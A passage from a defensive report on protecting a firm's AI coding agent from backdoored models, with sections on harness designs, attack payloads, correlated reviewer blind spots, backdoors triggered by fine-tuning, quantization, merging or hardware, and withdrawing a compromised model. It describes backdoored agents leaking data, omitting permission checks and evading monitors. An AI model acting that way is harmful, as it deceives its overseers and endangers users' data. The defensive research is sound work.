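Bhattarai and Vu intend Trinity to remain secure even if an attacker fully controls the planner. Its structure supports this, but two of their sample policies need care. One requires a person's confirmation before the agent reads confidential data, but only if the most recent input came from an untrusted source. A backdoor triggered by an employee's own request would avoid that check. The other blocks confidential data from outgoing email unless a Declassify action comes first. The planner can propose that action, so the firm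 would have to make sure that only a person could approve it.

Agent libOS doesn't rely on the model being trustworthy. Zhang assumes that an attacker may control the model's output, and the permissions come from the firm's own configuration. The weak point is the shell, because any program the agent is allowed to start can use all the powers of the account it runs under. The firm would therefore need to run the whole system in a container or virtual machine.

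TACIT also assumes that the main model may be under the attacker's control. It trusts only a separate local model, which processes classified data and returns results that stay classified. If that model had a backdoor, it could falsify a summary, but it would have no tools to send the data out. TACIT suits passwords and customer records better than source code, because a coding agent's main model has to read the code it edits.

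Some other defences use a model to set the rules, which reintroduces the problem. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Progent uses a language model to write its policy based on the user's task and update it as the agent works, although ordinary code enforces the policy. If that model and the planner were built on the same backdoored base model, the trigger might affect both.

The published tests of these designs used malicious prompts, planted text or scripted actions, not models with backdoors in their weights. The firm can partly make up for this by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden action its staff can think of, and checking which ones the harness carries out.

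### Four payloads against the coding agent

| Payload | What stops it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and running a remote script | Network allow-list, with the sandbox as a second barrier | A script on an approved site |
| Uploading a secrets file | Keeping secrets out of the sandbox, then labels and the allow-list | Data hidden in traffic to an approved service |
| Writing subtly insecure code | No boundary around the agent | The code, once the firm releases it |
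| Giving a person bad advice | No boundary around the agent | The advice |

Hu and colleagues tested a payload that fetches and runs a script. If the allow-list contains only the package store and the bug tracker, the download fails. The same allow-list blocks the download in an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, where an honest agent finds an instruction in a project's README file to download a program, so the firm doesn't need to know which kind of attack it has stopped. If the attacker puts the script on an approved site, the sandbox confines it to the files for one task, and the firm can delete the sandbox when the task ends.

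**Uploading secrets.** The simplest defence is to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. If a service requires a password, an adapter outside the sandbox can add it to the agent's request. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, showed that backdoored agents can leak stored user data through ordinary tool calls. They recommend host allow-lists and separating the right to read private data from the right to send anything, though they haven't tested either. The firm can't withhold its source code from the agent, so the labels and the allow-list have to protect it. Neither protects the code from the hosting company, which sees it anyway.

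**Writing insecure code.** Suppose the agent edits the function that displays an invoice. An honest agent would check that the user has logged in and that the invoice belongs to the user's company. A malicious agent could leave out the company check. The monitor can't distinguish the two edits because both change the same file with the same labels. The tests will also pass unless one covers this case. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of an agent's work from TACIT's guarantees.

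The firm can bar the agent from releasing code and require a security analyser and a human reviewer to approve each change. These steps may catch the fault, but a reviewer who doesn't notice the missing check will approve the change. The code then runs in the customers' systems, where the agent's sandbox offers no protection. Least privilege can still help if the firm applies it to the product. If the database blocks access to another company's invoices, the missing check does much less harm.

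The agent can cause harm by giving bad advice. It might tell a developer that a security warning is a false alarm, or suggest a command to run on the developer's own computer. The developer has permissions that the agent lacks, and the harness doesn't limit how the developer uses them. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge the same limit in Trinity, which can control whether an agent may send an email but can't prevent a permitted email from containing harmful content.

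Programs, like people, can extend what an agent can do. If a build server automatically runs whatever is in the repository and also holds the firm's signing keys, an agent that can only edit the repository's files can use those keys indirectly. The firm should look for anything that acts on the agent's output with more permissions than the agent has, and either reduce those permissions or add a check before it acts.

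### Adding a second model

No monitor can judge whether code is subtly unsafe, so many firms will want another model to review it. The review is more useful if the two models make different mistakes.

Independently written programs can fail together more often than engineers once hoped. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. Although the students worked separately, they tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

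Language models have much more in common than those students did, since their training data overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, chance alone would give 33%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

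These studies measured answers to test questions, so they don't show how often two models would miss the same security flaw. That rate affects how many flaws get past a reviewing model. Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 changes, 100 of which contain a security flaw, and the reviewing model misses 10% of flaws. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 10 flaws get through.

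If the two models share a base, and 70 of the 100 flaws come from a blind spot in it, the reviewer misses all 70 plus 10% of the other 30, for a total of 73. It catches 27 flaws instead of 90, a 70% reduction.

More reviewers with the same base would barely help. If *s* is the share of flaws in the common blind spot, *m* is each reviewer's miss rate on the others, and there are *k* reviewers whose remaining misses are independent, then:

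share of flaws that get through = s + (1 − s) × m^k

Two reviewers built on the same base model would both miss about 70 flaws in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if they had no common blind spot.

A deliberate backdoor could make the overlap worse, because the code under review may contain the same trigger that made the agent write the flaw, and that trigger might also affect a reviewer built on the same base model. Nobody has established how often a backdoor for writing bad code also makes a model approve it. Choosing a reviewer from another developer reduces this risk, but the same poisoned web pages could be in both developers' training data. An attacker can also target both the agent and the reviewer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks designed separately against a model and its guard together got past both.

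The firm can measure how often two candidate reviewers miss the same flaws by planting known flaws in its own code. Suppose it plants 100, and each model misses 10. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same flaw about once. If they miss seven of the same flaws, the second model catches only three of the ten that the first one missed. The firm might then gain more from a conventional security analyser, or from tests written by someone who hasn't seen the agent's code, even if either catches fewer flaws overall than the second model.

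## Checking again after each change, and withdrawing a bad model

Every test result and signature applies to one version of a model, and few products stay on one version for long. The accounting firm might get a new adapter from its contractor or move to a cheaper host. Either change can alter how the agent behaves. A malicious supplier can also prepare a model that behaves well until a customer makes an ordinary change of this kind.

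### Behaviour that a later step switches on

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, planted dormant behaviours in small language models, then fine-tuned the models on harmless public datasets as a customer would. One behaviour inserted an advertising phrase into answers. Before fine-tuning, the phrase appeared in 0.3% of answers. After fine-tuning on maths problems, it appeared in 27.5% of answers from one model and 65.3% from another. After fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset, the rate stayed below 1% in both. A firm that fine-tuned the model once without trouble could still activate the behaviour the next time, with different data.

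Fine-tuning an image classifier can activate a hidden backdoor. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) describes a trigger that worked on fewer than 1% of images before the customer's fine-tuning and on more than 99% afterwards. Seven backdoor detectors failed to flag the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a similar result for BadBone, an attack that stays dormant until the customer adapts an image model through prompt learning, a method that needs little computation. Nobody has recorded BadBone in a deployed system.

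Compression can have the same effect. *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, first showed that a language model could behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the result to nine variants of GGUF, a common format for compressed models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues tested two translation models on synthetic military messages. Neither model swapped the words for friend and enemy at 16 bits, but after compression to 4 bits, one swapped 82% of them and the other 85%.

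Copies of a model compressed to the same number of bits can behave differently, because compression methods differ. Dardini and colleagues prepared one of the models to misbehave at 8 bits, where it swapped 84% of the terms. It swapped 46% in one 4-bit format and 5% in two others. A test that finds no misbehavior in one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence about a 4-bit copy made with a different method.

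Merging can also turn acceptable models into a harmful one. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of tampered models. The merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the untampered originals. The paper calls the tampered models about as safe as the originals before merging, but its figures show that tampering alone raised the rate for one model based on Llama 2 from 3.1% to 26.3%. A buyer could have noticed that increase by comparing the model with the original. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking models before and after a merge.

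In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a switch that works without changing the weights. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model ran on a Mac, an ordinary greeting made Codex open the Calculator app, but on an NVIDIA A100 processor the same greeting got only a polite reply. The weight files on the two machines had identical SHA-256 hashes. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) traces the difference to how the two machines handle extremely small numbers. CertiK planted the behaviour itself, so the demonstration shows that such a switch is possible but not how reliably it would work on other machines.

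Academic researchers have built similar switches. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) cites recent studies that used numerical differences between platforms to activate backdoors in language models. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel a chosen image on one NVIDIA processor but not on another, and succeeded in at least about 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of processors. One step of training on clean data removed most of these backdoors. But further training isn't a general fix, because it activated the behaviour in *Watch your steps*.

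Tests should therefore use the version that will run, on the hardware it will run on. Retesting works well when the change alone triggers the misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of ordinary answers after a change, 44 independent requests have a 99% chance of showing the fault at least once, provided that someone recognises it. Retesting works much less well for the image backdoors, which still need a secret trigger after the customer's fine-tuning.

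### Changes without an attacker

Ordinary changes can also weaken the safeguards of a model that nobody has tampered with. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned an unmodified 3-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless coding examples. Attempts to get round its safeguards worked 4.4% of the time before the fine-tuning and 42.7% afterwards. The accounting firm's contractor trains its adapter on the same kind of material.

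A new host may use a different inference engine, the software that runs a model on a server. Pape and colleagues ran the same weights on the same type of processor with several engines. Changing the engine changed one model's score on a maths benchmark by up to 16.6 percentage points, and its vulnerability to attempts to bypass its safeguards by 8.9 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 13% of coding problems with one engine and 18% with two others.

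Compression without malicious tampering seems to do less damage. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study that found 4-bit models largely kept their trustworthiness, although good scores on ordinary tasks could hide the remaining risks.

### What each change voids

A change voids a piece of evidence if the firm must collect it again before relying on it. In this table, isolation means the limits the harness places on the agent, such as its sandbox and network rules.

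| Change | Identity | Training record | Behaviour tests | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter | Base still verified; adapter needs its own check | Covers the base only | Void | Holds |
| Merge | Void | Covers the parents, not the merge | Void | Holds |
| Quantization | Void, unless someone reproduces the compression | Covers the original weights only | Void | Holds |
| New host | Hashes hold, but the firm needs evidence that this host runs those files | Holds | Void | Check again who can see the data and what the servers can reach |
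| New prompt or tools | Model still verified; harness needs a new manifest | Holds | Void | Holds for a new prompt; void for new tools |
| Silent API update | Void | Void | Void | Holds if the firm runs the harness |

The row for prompts is strict because changing the system prompt was enough to hide the preference for owls in the experiments by Vo and colleagues. New tools can undo isolation by opening a route that nobody considered, as the shared package registry did at OpenAI.

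Repeating every behaviour test after every small change would take a lot of work. A reasonable compromise is to run the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks and investigate the differences. Dardini and colleagues suggest that comparing a model's answers before and after compression could expose attacks that don't show up in general quality scores. The firm can run the full set of tests only when there is a new base model, a merge or a new compression method, or when it can't explain a difference.

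### Pinning a version

Pinning means naming the exact version a product may use and refusing any other until someone has tested it. For downloaded files, the firm can pin the hash. For a model behind an API, it can usually only request a dated version by name. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, notes that clients often can't verify which model is answering. Similarly, Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders can't confirm that the system tested in a published safety test is the one they are using. An API customer should therefore run its comparison tasks on a schedule, since the model can change without notice.

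Pinning a model file doesn't help if the file is no longer available. In *Model Consoles*, a support thread for the Olares app store, staff explain that a model's developers unexpectedly deleted its 4-bit file, so the store had to withdraw that version. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it, so the accounting firm should store its own copy of every file it depends on, including the 16-bit base.

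Pinning a model version also preserves its faults. A firm that never updates will keep running a bad model until somebody tells it to stop, and will then need a replacement quickly. *When the Model Retires* cites evidence that prompts written for one model can lose substantial accuracy on another until someone reworks them. The firm should therefore choose a fallback model in advance and test its own prompts on it.

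### Models that outlived their withdrawal

Deleting a model from a public site doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and removed it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Nobody had shown the model was dangerous, but if it was, Microsoft could no longer withdraw those copies.

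Users can also organise to keep withdrawn models available. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models depicting real people, users coordinated on Discord to copy them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A Hugging Face account called Machine Learning Backup describes its contents as deleted material that it scraped and backed up.

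Warning only the people who downloaded the original model would miss many of those affected. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that when a model has descendants (models built from it), their combined downloads usually exceed its own, often by a large margin. It also found that removed models leave gaps in the record of which models were built from which. A site that deletes a bad model's page may therefore erase the information that users of its descendants need to trace the problem. It would do better to block the download and leave the page up with a warning.

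A supplier could keep more control by making weights usable only on approved machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on such a proposal from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. This kind of lock couldn't recall weights that are already public.

### Reporting a flaw

Conventional software has long-established organisations that pass reports of security flaws to everyone affected, whereas AI has many separate reporting channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 of these channels and found that eight coordinated with other organisations and three accepted anonymous reports. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left other details to free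 text, although developers need to know the version and how the reporter accessed the model.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which lets someone fill in one form and send it to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. The form has only six required questions and produces a report that software can read. Several recipients have committed to connecting to the system, but no one has yet measured whether it leads to faster fixes. It also doesn't solve the downstream firm's main problem, because Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, APIs or shared training data.

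*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a partial answer, in which a coordination centre labels each report with the models concerned and organisations subscribe to the labels relevant to them. The accounting firm could subscribe to its base model's label. Cursor's customers couldn't have done this for Composer 2 at launch, because they didn't know its base model.

### Withdrawing the coding agent's base model

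Suppose researchers discover that the accounting firm's base model has a backdoor. When a certain folder name appears in a request, the model leaves permission checks out of the code it writes. The firm has compressed the base itself, and its hosting company runs the 4-bit copy with the contractor's adapter. The firm should:

1. **Stop the harm and keep the evidence.** It suspends the agent and saves the weights, settings and logs before anyone deletes them. It also replaces any password or key that the agent could have read.
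2. **Find every copy and descendant.** The base's hash will find exact copies but not the 4-bit version. The firm has to search its manifests for anything that names the base as a parent, and ask its suppliers the same question. For models with no recorded parent, it can use the ancestry tests.
3. **Test its own version.** With a known trigger, this is quick. The firm runs the same coding requests with and without the folder name, on the deployed files and hardware. If the fault doesn't appear, the firm should still replace the model, because a later change might bring the fault back.
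4. **Block the files.** The old signatures will still verify, because the files haven't changed. The firm therefore needs a list of forbidden hashes that its software checks before loading any model, and the host should use the same list.
5. **Replace or isolate each product.** Going back to an earlier release of the same base may not help, since both releases could have learned from the same poisoned text.

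If the researchers had instead found that someone had stolen the base developer's signing identity, the firm would have to distrust everything signed with it since the theft.

Isolation is an acceptable stopgap for some products. If the search turns up a support chatbot built on the same base, the firm could keep it for a few weeks while testing a replacement, provided the chatbot has no tools and staff read its answers before sending them. The coding agent has to stop work on the product at once, because no sandbox can detect a missing permission check. The contractor will have to train a new adapter for the replacement base. DoorDash's estimate of six months for one deeply embedded model suggests how long a difficult replacement can take. The House committee chairmen warn that removing Chinese models from American systems could take years.

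If the firm has distilled a smaller model from the agent, it should test that model with the folder name too. A clean result is weak evidence that the smaller model is safe, especially if it has the same base model as the agent. Retraining a small model from an unrelated teacher probably takes less work than investigating the existing one thoroughly. The contractor can reuse real bug fixes to train the new adapter, but should discard any that the bad model generated.

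**Code the agent wrote** remains in the product after the model has gone. Suppose the logs list 10,000 changes by the agent, 40 of them from sessions where the folder name appeared. People should review those 40 first, with help from tools that don't use the same foundation model. They should then review the 960 other changes that affect logins, payments or permissions, because the backdoor may have triggers that nobody has found.

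That leaves 9,000 changes. If reviewers check 300 of them at random and find no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, assuming the reviewers would recognise a fault. Up to 90 changes could still be faulty. Whether to review the rest depends on what the code protects. If the faulty code has already reached customers, the firm has to send them a corrected version and tell them what an attacker could have done.

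The firm should also report its findings to the base developer, the contractor, the host and a flaw database. The report should give the hashes of the base and the compressed copy, the adapter, the compression settings, the inference engine and the type of processor, as well as the number of attempts and how many produced the fault. Other firms whose models derive from the same base can use those details to judge whether the fault is likely to have persisted in theirs.
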